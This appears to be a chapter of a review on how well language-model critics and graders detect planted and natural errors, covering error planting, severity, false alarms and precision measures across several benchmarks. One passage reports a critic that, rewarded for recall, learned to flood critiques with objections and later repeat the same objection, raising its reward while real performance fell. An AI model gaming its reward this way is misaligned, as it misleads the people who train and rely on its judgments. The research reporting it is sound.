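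Detailed criteria don't guarantee that critics and people will be equally strict, either. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared critics with teaching assistants on 56 student projects, using 22 items worth 100 points. Unlike most critics of proofs, all seven models gave lower marks than the teaching assistants on average. The gap was 48.1 points for GPT-6 Sol and 41.2 for Claude Opus 5.5. Some of it may be explained by the critics using a slightly modified marking scheme and having no report from running the students' code.

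Opus 5.5 nevertheless had the highest correlation with the teaching assistants' marks, 0.74. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest, 0.46, but its mean absolute error was 14.0 points, compared with 41.4 for Opus. A teacher could correct much of Opus's error by adding about 41 points to every mark. Haiku's marks are harder to correct because their main problem is that they rank the projects differently from the teaching assistants' marks.

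## Do critics miss small errors more often than large ones?

A score for a whole response doesn't show which errors the critic noticed, so researchers plant an error in a good response, knowing where it is and roughly how serious it should be. Critics find blatant planted errors more often than subtle ones. But for the best critics in recent tests the difference is modest, and some of the errors they miss most often would do serious damage.

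### How to plant an error

Suppose a correct solution to the razor problem reads: "Two packs hold eight razors. Heather pays $2. Each razor costs $2 ÷ 8 = 25 cents." A researcher could change only "eight" to "ten". The two versions then form a *minimal pair*, two texts that differ in only one respect. If a critic consistently treats them differently, the planted error must be the reason.

Someone also has to check that the altered version is worse and that the change has no side effects. Here, one side effect is that the first sentence gives ten razors while the last still divides by eight, so a critic can spot the error without knowing how many razors are in a pack. Changing the last sentence to "$2 ÷ 10 = 20 cents" removes this clue but alters more of the text.

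Planting errors in long documents needs a more elaborate procedure, and *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes one for scientific papers. A program picks out passages that could hold an error, and a language model writes a faulty replacement and explains what is wrong with it. The error goes into the paper after two rounds of checks. The researchers also inspected 40 of the planted errors by hand.

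A critic can succeed by describing the error in its comments, giving the altered version a lower score, or choosing the original when it sees both. It may succeed in one of these ways but not another, for example by mentioning an error without changing the score.

### Noticing an error and weighing it

In *DEMETR*, Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) ran an early large test of this kind on critics that score translations. They took 100 sentences from each of ten languages, translated them into English with Google Translate and repaired any serious mistakes. They then damaged each translation in up to 35 ways, which gave 31,000 examples.

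They called an error minor if readers could easily recover the meaning, such as a missing final full stop. A major error loses some detail, as when "church" becomes "building". A critical error removes or falsifies crucial information, such as the year a consulate opened.

The researchers tested 14 scoring programs. Seven compare the letters or words of a translation with those of a human translation, and the other seven use language models much smaller than today's chatbots. The table shows how often five of the programs scored the original above the damaged version.

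| Program | Minor | Major | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU (compares words) | 72.5% | 83.4% | 80.3% |
| chrF2 (compares letters and words) | 83.7% | 92.2% | 91.3% |
| BERTScore (language model) | 98.5% | 96.2% | 98.1% |
| COMET (language model) | 93.5% | 93.0% | 96.2% |
| COMET-QE (language model, no human translation) | 89.9% | 76.7% | 84.5% |

The two programs that compare text did worst on minor errors. Four of the seven that use language models, including BERTScore and COMET-QE, did best on them. So even in 2022, critics did not always miss small errors more often than large ones.

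A critic that notices every error can still give the wrong ones the largest penalties. To measure this, Karpinska and colleagues divided the loss of score from a planted error by the loss from deleting the whole translation:

sensitivity = (score of original − score of damaged version) / (score of original − score of empty text)

Suppose a program scores the original text 0.90 and an empty text 0.10. If a wrong year lowers the score to 0.865, the sensitivity is the drop of 0.035 divided by the range of 0.80, or about 0.044. BERTScore's average sensitivity to wrong numbers was about the same. Its average for putting the whole sentence in lower case was 0.33, more than seven times as high, even though that change doesn't mislead readers.

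COMET-QE had the same problem. Its sensitivity was 0.41 when two neighbouring words were swapped, but only 0.16 when a "not" was added or removed. When it had to choose between a correct translation and an unrelated sentence, it was right about half the time, no better than guessing. A critic has to compare a fluent sentence with the source to detect that it is about the wrong subject.

### Errors that leave the score unchanged

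Critics that follow written instructions can fail in more ways. For *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024), Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo answer 500 prompts and then insert 22 kinds of errors into its own answers. Students reviewed every altered answer and kept 1,884 that deserved a lower score. The researchers added 516 answers with harmless changes, such as paraphrases, that deserved the same score as the originals.

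GPT-4-turbo was also the strongest critic when no reference answer was available, but it often gave the faulty answer the same score as the original. The table shows how often its score changed under two sets of instructions.

| Kind of answer | Score and explanation | With a marking guide |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 46% | 27% |
| Errors in long-form writing | 43% | 15% |
| Failures to follow instructions | 43% | 20% |
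| Reasoning errors | 75% | 67% |
| Harmless changes | 29% | 4% |

The last row suggests that simpler instructions did not work better for scoring single answers, contrary to what Doddapaneni and colleagues conclude. Without the marking guide, the score changed for 29% of the answers that had no new fault, so many of the other changes in that column may also be random. If we subtract this background rate, planted factual errors account for changes in 17% of cases without the guide and 23% with it. For reasoning errors, the figures are 46% and 63%. The simpler instructions still did better only for long-form writing, by 14% to 11%.

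The marking guide also used a scale of only 1 to 3, which left little room to penalise one misspelled word. But widening it to 1 to 5 helped only slightly.

Reasoning errors were much easier for GPT-4-turbo to detect than the other kinds. One category of them changed the final answer but kept the correct working, which left the contradiction described above. A factual error usually creates no such contradiction. "Electricity" and "magnetism" fit equally well into many sentences, so only a critic that knows the fact can tell which is right.

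The researchers looked for cases where the critic named the error in its explanation but didn't change its score. They found some, but counting them as successes improved the results only a little. For most of the missed errors, the critic neither changed its score nor mentioned the error in its explanation.

Giving the critic the original answer as a reference helped more. GPT-4-turbo then gave full marks to only 4% of the answers with reasoning errors and 11% of those with factual errors, but still gave full marks to 49% of those that failed to follow instructions. Llama 3 70B gave full marks to at most 5% of faulty answers of any kind, but it also withheld full marks from 87% of the answers with harmless changes.

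### Errors planted in scientific papers

More recent tests ask critics to review whole papers. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, varied severity directly. They took 15 recent papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning and planted 357 errors of four types at three levels:

| Type | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | slightly misquotes a value | credits a paper with the wrong method | reverses a cited paper's conclusion |
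| Numbers | changes the second decimal place | swaps two digits | percentages add up to more than 100% |
| Mathematics | flips the sign of a less important term | uses the wrong operator | equates quantities with incompatible units |
| General | typo | methods don't match the results | abstract contradicts the paper |

Each paper had three faulty copies with four errors each, so that every combination of error type and level appeared once, except in one paper that had too few equations for the mathematical errors. Three language models from different companies checked whether each review reported each error. All three verdicts matched in 93.5% of cases, though the researchers compared the verdicts with a person's for only one paper.

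The critics included three general models, each with two prompts. One prompt was a one-sentence request for a journal referee's report, and the other had 978 lines of instructions about what to check. The researchers also tested their own system, Skepthical, which combines models from several companies, runs code to check calculations and reads the cited papers. The table shows the share of planted errors that each critic found, with astrophysics before the slash and machine learning after it.

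| Critic | Citations | Numbers | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 22% / 29% | 80% / 80% | 61% / 64% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 18% / 58% | 80% / 91% | 61% / 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 9% / 13% | 56% / 56% | 37% / 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 21% / 58% | 79% / 84% | 53% / 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 4% / 0% | 13% / 4% | 12% / 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 11% / 27% | 58% / 58% | 37% / 51% |
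| Skepthical | 47% / 53% | 80% / 91% | 71% / 77% |

Nearly every critic detected a larger share of blatant errors than subtle ones, averaged over the four error types. Only two critics, both small open-weight models that specialise in reviewing, found less than 5% of the errors even at the blatant level.

The best systems, Skepthical and the long-prompt versions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent), found between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors. Their overall rates in the two fields average about 71%. If the range for subtle errors also covers both fields, these systems found at most about 76% of the clear and blatant errors on average, and the gap between subtle errors and the rest is at most about 17 points.

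The choice of model and prompt mattered more. With the short prompt, GPT-5.5 found a share of the errors about 50 percentage points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Switching Claude Code from the short prompt to the long one raised the share it found by 32 points in astrophysics and 39 points in machine learning. Some of that gain probably comes from errors that the agent would have noticed with the short prompt but not reported. A journal referee who finds a typo in the third decimal place of a table may reasonably not mention it.

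### Severity or detectability?

The words "subtle" and "blatant" describe how visible an error is, but the levels also differ in how much harm the errors do. Percentages that add up to 130% are both more harmful and easier to notice than an error in the second decimal place. We therefore can't tell whether detection rises between levels because the errors are more visible or because they are more harmful.

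Citation errors are a better comparison. Reversing a cited paper's conclusion has the highest severity in the scheme, but the sentence still reads well and nothing else in the text contradicts it. In astrophysics, no general model found more than 22% of the citation errors, while Skepthical, which had to open the cited papers, found 47%. The errors were the same, so the improvement must come from how easily the critics could detect them.

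Without opening any papers, GPT-5.5 with the long prompt found 58% of the citation errors in machine learning and 18% in astrophysics. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models knew more of the machine-learning literature. They also judged that general knowledge of the field was enough to find 14 of the 45 citation errors in machine learning, but only 4 of the 45 in astrophysics. The comparison is imperfect because different models planted the errors (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in astrophysics and Gemini 3.1 Pro in machine learning), and one may have chosen more obvious mistakes.

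Missing information is even harder to notice. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The critics found nearly all of the first set, so he made the errors harder to find, partly by deleting important passages. In the final version, GPT-5.5 found 71 errors, the most of any system. The seven errors that no system found were all deletions.

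One of them removed a paper's preregistration details and its statement that it reported every measure, experimental condition and excluded participant. Without these, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the one that worked. The omission could undermine the whole paper, but a critic sees only a text that doesn't mention preregistration or complete reporting.

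*FLAWS* (2025) tests critics on severe errors, using 713 cases in which a planted error invalidates a central claim of a paper. GPT-5, the best model tested, located the error in only 39.1% of cases, even with ten guesses for each. The researchers deliberately made the errors challenging, so this rate doesn't apply to severe errors in general, but it does show that a strong critic can miss an error that ruins a paper's argument.

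The examples so far fill all four combinations of severity and detectability:

| | Easy to detect | Hard to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | sentence in lower case, repeated word | wrong second decimal place |
| Severe | percentages that add up to 130% | reversed citation, missing statement about excluded data |

These results suggest that most misses happen because the error is hard to detect. Many severe errors are easier to find because they create a contradiction or an absurd result. When a severe error creates neither, its severity does little to make it easier to find.

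Researchers could test this more directly by defining an error's severity independently of how visible it is. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) partly does this by mapping a paper as a network of connected statements and classifying planted contradictions by how much they could affect the paper's validity. Using such a map, researchers could plant equally visible contradictions in a statement that supports the main result and in one that supports nothing. If critics found both equally often, severity by itself would not affect detection.

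### Do scores fall in step with the damage?

A critic that weighs errors sensibly should take more points off a response with more or larger errors. Karpinska and colleagues ran a small test of this by repeating the last word of a sentence, so that it appeared twice in one version and four times in another. COMET-QE's sensitivity was 0.46 for the first and 0.72 for the second, so three extra copies lowered the score about 1.6 times as much as one.

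That seems reasonable, because one extra copy shows that something is wrong, and readers can ignore the others. The problem is the size of the penalties. Four copies of a harmless word received 72% of the penalty for deleting the entire translation, while adding or removing "not" received 16%.

The tests on scientific papers measure whether critics report errors, not how much those errors would lower a score. They also don't vary the number of errors. Each faulty copy in the study by Zubeldia and colleagues has four errors (or three, where there were too few equations). The researchers checked whether a blatant error distracted critics from a subtle one in the same copy, and found no measurable effect. They could not afford copies with a single error, which they would have needed to test whether critics find a larger share of errors when there is only one.

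A proper test would add one, two, four and eight errors of equal severity to the same response and have the critic score every version without seeing the others. If the scores dropped after the first error and then stayed level, the critic would be useful for separating correct from incorrect responses but poor at grading the incorrect ones.

### Are planted errors like natural ones?

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, OpenAI researchers McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained and tested critics of computer code on both inserted and natural bugs. They paid experienced programmers to add subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written. The programmers could test their bugs on a critic, and the researchers asked them to choose bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts. The natural bugs came from ChatGPT answers that a human reviewer had already marked down for a clear problem.

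The planted bugs were more severe on average than the natural ones, but people found them harder to catch. If critics and reviewers mainly missed small errors, we would expect the opposite. Much of this result comes from how the bugs were selected, because a person had noticed every natural bug in the set, while the planted bugs were meant to escape notice.

The researchers trained a critic, CriticGPT, mostly on code with planted bugs. It found many more planted bugs than human reviewers did, even though the reviewers spent about 50 minutes on each example. On natural bugs, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time, so training on planted bugs helped with natural ones too.

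From training on planted bugs, the version of CriticGPT without an added search step also learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among those bugs. As a result, it did better relative to ordinary ChatGPT on planted bugs than on natural ones, a difference that testing only on planted bugs would not have shown.

Planted errors can each look natural but be less varied as a set than real ones. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), models wrote faulty programs in the style of students. Annotators took 164 of the 196 programs for human work and rated their errors as more plausible than those of real students. But about 68% of the models' errors were either faulty conditions or mistakes at the limits of a range. The students' errors were more varied, and 28% fitted none of the named categories.

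On a narrow enough task, planted errors can match natural ones closely. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) compared the two for multiplication. The researchers took 100 solutions in which a model had made a calculation error, went back to the step before each error, and generated 10,000 artificial errors. These included nearly all of the model's own mistakes. Training on such errors still failed to teach models to correct themselves, so planted errors that closely match natural ones won't necessarily work as well for every purpose.

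The mix of errors can change a critic's result. Suppose a critic finds 90% of arithmetic errors and 30% of omissions. On a test with equal numbers of each, it finds 60% of the errors. If omissions make up 80% of the errors in real responses, it finds only 42% of the errors there. Litvak spread his errors evenly over many categories and says that nobody knows how common each category is in real papers.

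He suggests estimating this from the errors that critics report, with a correction for how often they miss each kind. If critics find 10% of planted omissions, for example, each omission they report in real papers would count as ten. He also points out that this method can't estimate the frequency of errors that critics never find.

### Do better models make errors that are harder to find?

Natural errors also change as models improve. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained OpenAI models of five sizes to summarise texts and criticise summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). People found a flaw in more than 85% of the summaries from the weakest model, but in less than 70% of those from the strongest.

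Fewer reported flaws could mean that there were fewer flaws to find, so the researchers also looked at just the summaries in which people had found something wrong. Even among these, any given critic wrote helpful critiques less often when a stronger model had written the summary, which means the remaining flaws were harder to explain.

Larger models wrote helpful critiques of their own flawed summaries more often than smaller models did, even though the flaws in their summaries were harder to find. The results on artificial tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers, were less consistent, and Saunders and colleagues say they have no strong reason to think the trend is fundamental.

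They also tested whether people could find planted errors. Writers produced summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw, which reviewers found 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with eight critiques from a model. Reviewers found a flaw in 54% of the model's own summaries without its help and in 78% with it. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but the reviewers also found more major and critical ones.

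Critics are not always good enough to help people judge code. McAleese and colleagues collected correct and incorrect solutions to difficult programming problems by sampling ChatGPT many times. Reviewers had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions was correct, and could not run the code. An early critic about the size of GPT-4 did not help them significantly. The researchers suspect that one critique was not enough to judge solutions that each took many attempts to produce. These experiments are from 2022 and 2024, and newer critics may do better.

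### Blind spots that critic and author share

Planted errors also differ from natural ones in that whoever plants an error knows it is wrong, while a model may make a natural error because it has learned something false. If the same model then acts as the critic, it may accept the error for the same reason.

Suppose that 60 of a model's 100 natural errors are slips and the other 40 come from false beliefs. When the model critiques its own responses, it finds 80% of the slips but none of the errors it believes to be true, so it finds 48 errors in total. A second model is equally good at finding errors but shares the false beliefs behind only 20 of the 40 errors. It finds 80% of the slips and 80% of the other 20 errors, for a total of 64. Both models would score 80% on a test with planted slips.

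Gemini 2.5 Pro's leniency towards its own proofs, described in the last section, fits this pattern. But the model could also have favoured its own style, and the marks alone don't distinguish between the two explanations.

Litvak's results show that different models miss partly different errors. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, while combining the findings of all the general models raised the total from 71 to 91. Adding two commercial reviewing tools raised it to 93.

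Even so, the systems missed many of the same errors. The eleven systems in his main table each found between 30 and 71 of the 100 errors. If they had missed errors independently, the chance of all eleven missing a particular error would be less than 1 in 6,000, and we would expect them to find all 100 between them. Instead, all eleven missed seven of the errors. This doesn't prove that the models share false beliefs, because some errors may be very hard to find, and a deleted passage gives any reader few clues that something is missing.

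The tests on scientific papers are weak evidence on whether models have more trouble finding errors planted by a model from their own family. A Claude model planted the astrophysics errors and a Gemini model planted the machine-learning ones. With the long prompt, all three general models did better in machine learning than in astrophysics, GPT-5.5 by 20 points, Claude by 19 and Gemini by 14. Gemini's smaller gain is what we would expect if models had more trouble with their own family's errors, but Claude should then have gained more than GPT-5.5, and it didn't. The differences between the models' gains are also small compared with the margins of error, which are 5 to 9 points for each result.

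A critic may also fail to report a flaw that it can detect. Saunders and colleagues found that their models were better at judging whether an answer had a flaw than at explaining the flaw, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. By contrast, McAleese and colleagues found that critics could identify bugs that a classifier missed. They trained classifiers to recognise code with planted bugs, and in the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still found the bug about 54% of the time.

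Natural errors from several models would give a better test of shared blind spots. Each model would criticise its own errors and the others' errors, and people or programs would confirm the errors independently. If a model caught fewer of its own errors than equally capable critics did, it would probably have the same blind spot when criticising as when writing.

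## What do critics report when the response has no error?

Fully correct responses are at the top of the quality scale. They contain no errors to miss, so a critic's only possible mistake is a false alarm. A good critic shown the razor solution that correctly ends in 25 cents confirms the answer and reports no errors.

The number of planted errors a critic finds doesn't show how much sound material it also criticises. GPT-5.5 found 71 of the 100 errors that Litvak planted in psychology papers, but a critic that objected to everything would have found more.

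### Why flags become less reliable as responses improve

Suppose a critic flags 80% of flawed responses and 20% of correct ones. The table shows what happens when it reads 1,000 responses.

| Flawed responses | Flawed and flagged | Correct but flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 200 | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| 50 | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 10 | 8 | 198 | 4% |

The last column is the critic's precision. If p is the share of responses that are flawed, r the share of those that the critic flags, and f the share of correct responses that it flags, then

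precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

The critic's accuracy is 80% in every row. Its flags become less reliable only because there are more correct responses that it can wrongly flag. With 50 flawed responses in 1,000, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 1% for 80% of its flags to be right.

Better responses also tend to have subtler errors. If the critic in the third row found only half of the flawed responses, 12% of its flags would be right.

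Such a critic can still save a human reader some work. The 230 responses it flags in the third row include 40 of the 50 flawed ones, while 230 responses picked at random would include about 12. But letting a model rewrite every flagged response is risky. Even if it repairs all 40 flawed responses, it does more harm than good if it spoils more than 40 of the 190 correct ones (21%).

### Suspicion and skill

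A critic can find more errors because it is better at recognising them or because it is quicker to object. A simple model separates the two. Suppose the critic forms an impression of how suspicious each response looks. The impressions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for correct responses and on d for flawed ones. The critic objects if its impression is above a threshold c, so

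share of flawed responses flagged = Φ(d − c)

share of correct responses flagged = Φ(−c)

The table uses a d of 3 for obvious errors and 1 for subtle ones.

| Threshold | Correct responses flagged | Obvious errors found | Subtle errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7% | 93% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 99% | 69% |

Lowering the threshold more than doubles the share of subtle errors found, although the critic is no better at telling flawed responses from correct ones. A study that reported only the last column would appear to show a large improvement. If the study also reports the false-alarm rate, we can calculate d by converting both shares back to positions on the bell curve and subtracting. A critic that finds 50% of subtle errors and flags 2% of correct responses has a d of about 2, which makes it more skilled than the critic that finds 69% of subtle errors.

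Asking a critic to list a response's flaws probably lowers its threshold for reporting one, because the request implies that there are some. Definitions of a good critique can have the same effect. Lan and colleagues write that good feedback should find flaws and offer helpful suggestions for correction, a definition that leaves a critic little to say about a response that needs no correction.

Much of a critic's apparent success can come from a tendency to mark answers down whether or not they contain errors. In 2024, Llama 3 70B withheld full marks from at least 95% of faulty answers, but also from 87% of answers with harmless changes. If it caught exactly 95% of the faulty answers, its d in this model would be only about 0.5. Newer critics can mark down far fewer correct answers. In a 2026 test, ProofAutoGrader marked down only about 8% of correct proofs.

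A second critic that checks each objection, like the meta-verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2, could remove false alarms without making the first critic less likely to object. Suppose the second critic rejects 80% of the false alarms in the third row of the first table, along with 10% of the valid flags. That leaves 36 valid flags and 38 false alarms, so precision rises from 17% to 49%. The gain would be smaller if both critics tended to flag the same correct responses.

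### How CriticEval's critics handled correct responses

Most of the critics tested in CriticEval (2024) wrote better critiques of correct responses than of high-quality ones. On the test set, 24 of the 33 critics scored higher on correct responses, eight scored lower and one scored the same. On the development set, 21 of 25 scored higher.

GPT-4-turbo, the strongest critic, was an exception:

| Critic | High-quality responses | Correct responses |
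|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 7.86 | 6.07 |
| GLM-4 | 7.23 | 6.82 |
| Claude-instant | 5.29 | 6.17 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 4.63 | 6.04 |
| UltraCM-13B | 3.07 | 4.84 |
| Auto-J-13B | 4.24 | 3.10 |

GPT-4-turbo led GPT-3.5-turbo by more than three points on high-quality responses but by almost nothing on correct ones. GPT-4's score also fell in the development set, from 7.70 to 6.34. Weaker critics may approve of almost everything, while GPT-4 keeps looking for faults. This result would be odd if GPT-4 favoured its own writing, since it also wrote the correct responses.

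However, these scores aren't false-alarm rates, because a critique of a correct response can lose points for inventing an error, making a sensible suggestion that the reference critique lacks, or being vague.

The results for the last two critics in the table suggest that training a model to write critiques has no consistent effect on whether it does better on correct responses or high-quality ones. Auto-J and UltraCM both learned from GPT-4's critiques, but Auto-J did worse on correct responses than on high-quality ones, while UltraCM did better.

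Responses at the correct level may also have some flaws. Lan and colleagues report correlations between critics' marks and human marks within this level. These could not be calculated if every correct response had received the same human mark, so annotators must have rated some lower than others. The correlations are also a poor measure of how well a critic recognises a correct response. Baichuan2-13B had the highest, at 57, but its correlation over all responses was −7.

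Lan and colleagues also had annotators classify the faults in critiques. The categories include missed errors (E1) and correct content that the critic called wrong (E3).

| Critiques | Missed errors (E1) | Correct content called wrong (E3) | E3 for every 100 E1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, on one response | 18.0% | 16.4% | 91 |
| Human, on one response | 21.2% | 11.4% | 54 |
| GPT-4, on two responses | 16.7% | 11.3% | 68 |
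| Human, on two responses | 19.7% | 7.7% | 39 |

The percentages are shares of all the faults found in each group of critiques, so they don't show how often a critique had either fault. A critic with few faults could still have a large share of false alarms, meaning criticisms of correct content. The last column avoids this problem by comparing the two kinds of fault within the same critiques. GPT-4's critiques had about 1.7 times as many false alarms per missed error as human critiques did. The counts combine all quality levels, so they don't show whether GPT-4 raised more false alarms on correct responses than on flawed ones.

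### Naming the first wrong step

A critic can correctly flag a response as flawed but report a flaw that isn't there. *ProcessBench* (2024) guards against this by asking critics of mathematical solutions for the position of the first wrong step, or −1 if every step is right. It contains 3,400 solutions, mostly to competition and Olympiad problems, in which people have marked any errors.

The wrong razor solution could look like this, with steps numbered from 0 as in ProcessBench:

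- Step 0: Two packs hold eight razors.
- Step 1: Two packs cost $8.
- Step 2: The coupon reduces this to $6.
- Step 3: Each razor costs $6 ÷ 8 = 75 cents.

The right output is 1, because the second pack is free. A critic that answers 3 fails, even though the final price is wrong. Steps 2 and 3 follow correctly from a false premise, so people could disagree about whether they are errors. ProcessBench avoids this disagreement by asking only for the first error.

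The final score combines a, the share of flawed solutions in which the critic names the right step, with b, the share of correct solutions that it accepts:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

F1 is the harmonic mean of the shares a and b, so it stays low if either is low. A critic that never objects has an a of 0 and a b of 100%, which gives an F1 of 0, while an ordinary average would be 50%. A critic that always objects also has an F1 of 0.

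F1 still doesn't show which kind of mistake a critic makes. A critic that is right on 95% of flawed solutions and 65% of correct ones has an F1 of 77%, and so does a critic with those two numbers reversed. The first raises false alarms on 35% of correct solutions and the second on 5%. If one solution in twenty is flawed, and the critics report no error whenever they fail on a flawed solution, about 12% of the first critic's flags are right, compared with 41% of the second's. Anyone choosing a critic for good responses therefore needs to know its accuracy on flawed and correct solutions separately.

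The 2025 review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* summarises the original results. In late 2024, the open model QwQ-32B-Preview found errors about as well as GPT-4o but less well than o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length. Process reward models, which are critics that score each step, generally did worse than ordinary models prompted to critique, especially on harder problems.

These specialised critics still depend heavily on good step labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) introduces a training method, RSP, that improved on a conventionally supervised critic by 9.2% on ProcessBench. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which was trained on many more labelled steps, did best overall. A critic trained on automatically generated labels had a very low F1.

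After each step, the RSP critic estimates the probability that the solution is still valid, and it reports the first step where this probability falls below 0.5. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 would make it report errors less often, without retraining.

A critic that judges every step is more likely to raise a false alarm on a longer solution. If it wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, and these mistakes are independent, it raises a false alarm on 18% of correct ten-step solutions and 33% of correct twenty-step ones. False alarms also reduce its success on flawed solutions. If the first error is in the eleventh step, the critic must first accept ten correct steps, which happens 82% of the time. If it then recognises the error 90% of the time, it names the right step in 74% of such solutions.

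### Precision and recall over single objections

Written critiques often contain several objections, some right and some wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) score each objection separately in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. A language model extracts the separate points from a critic's text and from a human critique of the same two responses, then matches them. Precision and recall work as before, except that the human points replace the real errors. F1 here is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, unlike the F1 used in ProcessBench.

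Suppose a human critique makes four points and a critic makes five, three of which match the human's. The critic's precision is 60%, its recall 75% and its F1 67%. If the critic adds 15 more points and one of them matches the remaining human point, recall rises to 100%, but precision falls to 20% and F1 to 33%.

Wang and colleagues saw this in training. When they rewarded a critic for recall, it learned to produce far too many objections, and its reward rose while its results on other tests got worse. They switched to F1, but after long training the critic began repeating the same objection. They then told the matching model to check for repetition.

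Individual points were scored because correct verdicts often came with bad critiques. The critique was flawed in 26% of the cases where Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the better response, and in 34% of the cases where Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

To choose a measure, Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques as sound or unsound and checked how often each measure agreed with the labels. When Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the points in each critique to those in a human critique, recall over all points agreed with 46 labels and F1 over only the core points agreed with 45. Asking Gemini directly whether each critique was sound agreed with 36. The difference between the first two measures is too small to matter, but comparing with a human critique clearly helped.

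A 7-billion-parameter critic trained with the F1 reward chose the better response slightly more often than one rewarded only for correct choices, with average accuracies of 63.4% and 61.6% across seven tests. (The paper gives 64.8% for the first, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.) The F1-trained critic also used words such as "unusable" and "incorrect" more often, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often. Wang and colleagues regard this as a move away from superficial praise, but it could also mean that the critic objects more readily. Testing it on flawless responses would show whether it does.

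Their measure would need to change to test critics on responses with no errors. The reference would contain no objections, so calculating recall would mean dividing by zero. Precision would be 0% whether the critic raised one false objection or twenty. It is more informative to report how many correct responses the critic accepted and how many false objections it raised to each of the others.

### False alarm or minor complaint?

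An objection to a response labelled correct may be false, trivial or valid. A critic of the correct razor solution might say that a pack holds five razors, which is wrong, or that the second line leaves out a dollar sign, which could be true but hardly matters. A critic might also find a real error that the labellers missed, in which case the label needs correcting.

Whether a minor complaint counts as a false alarm depends on the test. ProcessBench treats a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. On the three-level scale in DeepSeekMath-V2, a proof with omitted details scores 0.5 instead of 1. The same objection to a small omission in the same proof could therefore be wrong on ProcessBench and right on the DeepSeekMath-V2 scale.

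Wang and colleagues remove minor complaints before matching, including those in the critic's text. They found this gave a better measure on average, but it lets a critic add any number of minor complaints without losing precision. Those complaints still take the reader's time and can take the place of more important ones. In one of their examples, a critic compared two messages to a friend who had lost his job and complained that "I'm so sorry to hear" might sound too somber. The human critique was about the other message, which told the friend not to stress and said that everything happens for a reason.

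In a more extreme case from CriticEval, a user asked how to detail a car, which means to clean it thoroughly, and the response explained how to remove the fuel tank and take the engine apart. GPT-3.5-turbo called this a comprehensive guide and suggested mentioning microfiber towels. The suggestion is sensible, so a count of false objections would not include it.

It is therefore better to count serious errors, minor complaints and false claims separately. Suppose people check the 190 flags on correct responses in the third row of the first table and find that 76 make a valid minor point. The critic then has 40 flags for serious errors, 76 for minor points and 114 that are false. About half of its flags are true, but someone who wants only the serious errors still has to read all 230 flags to find those 40.
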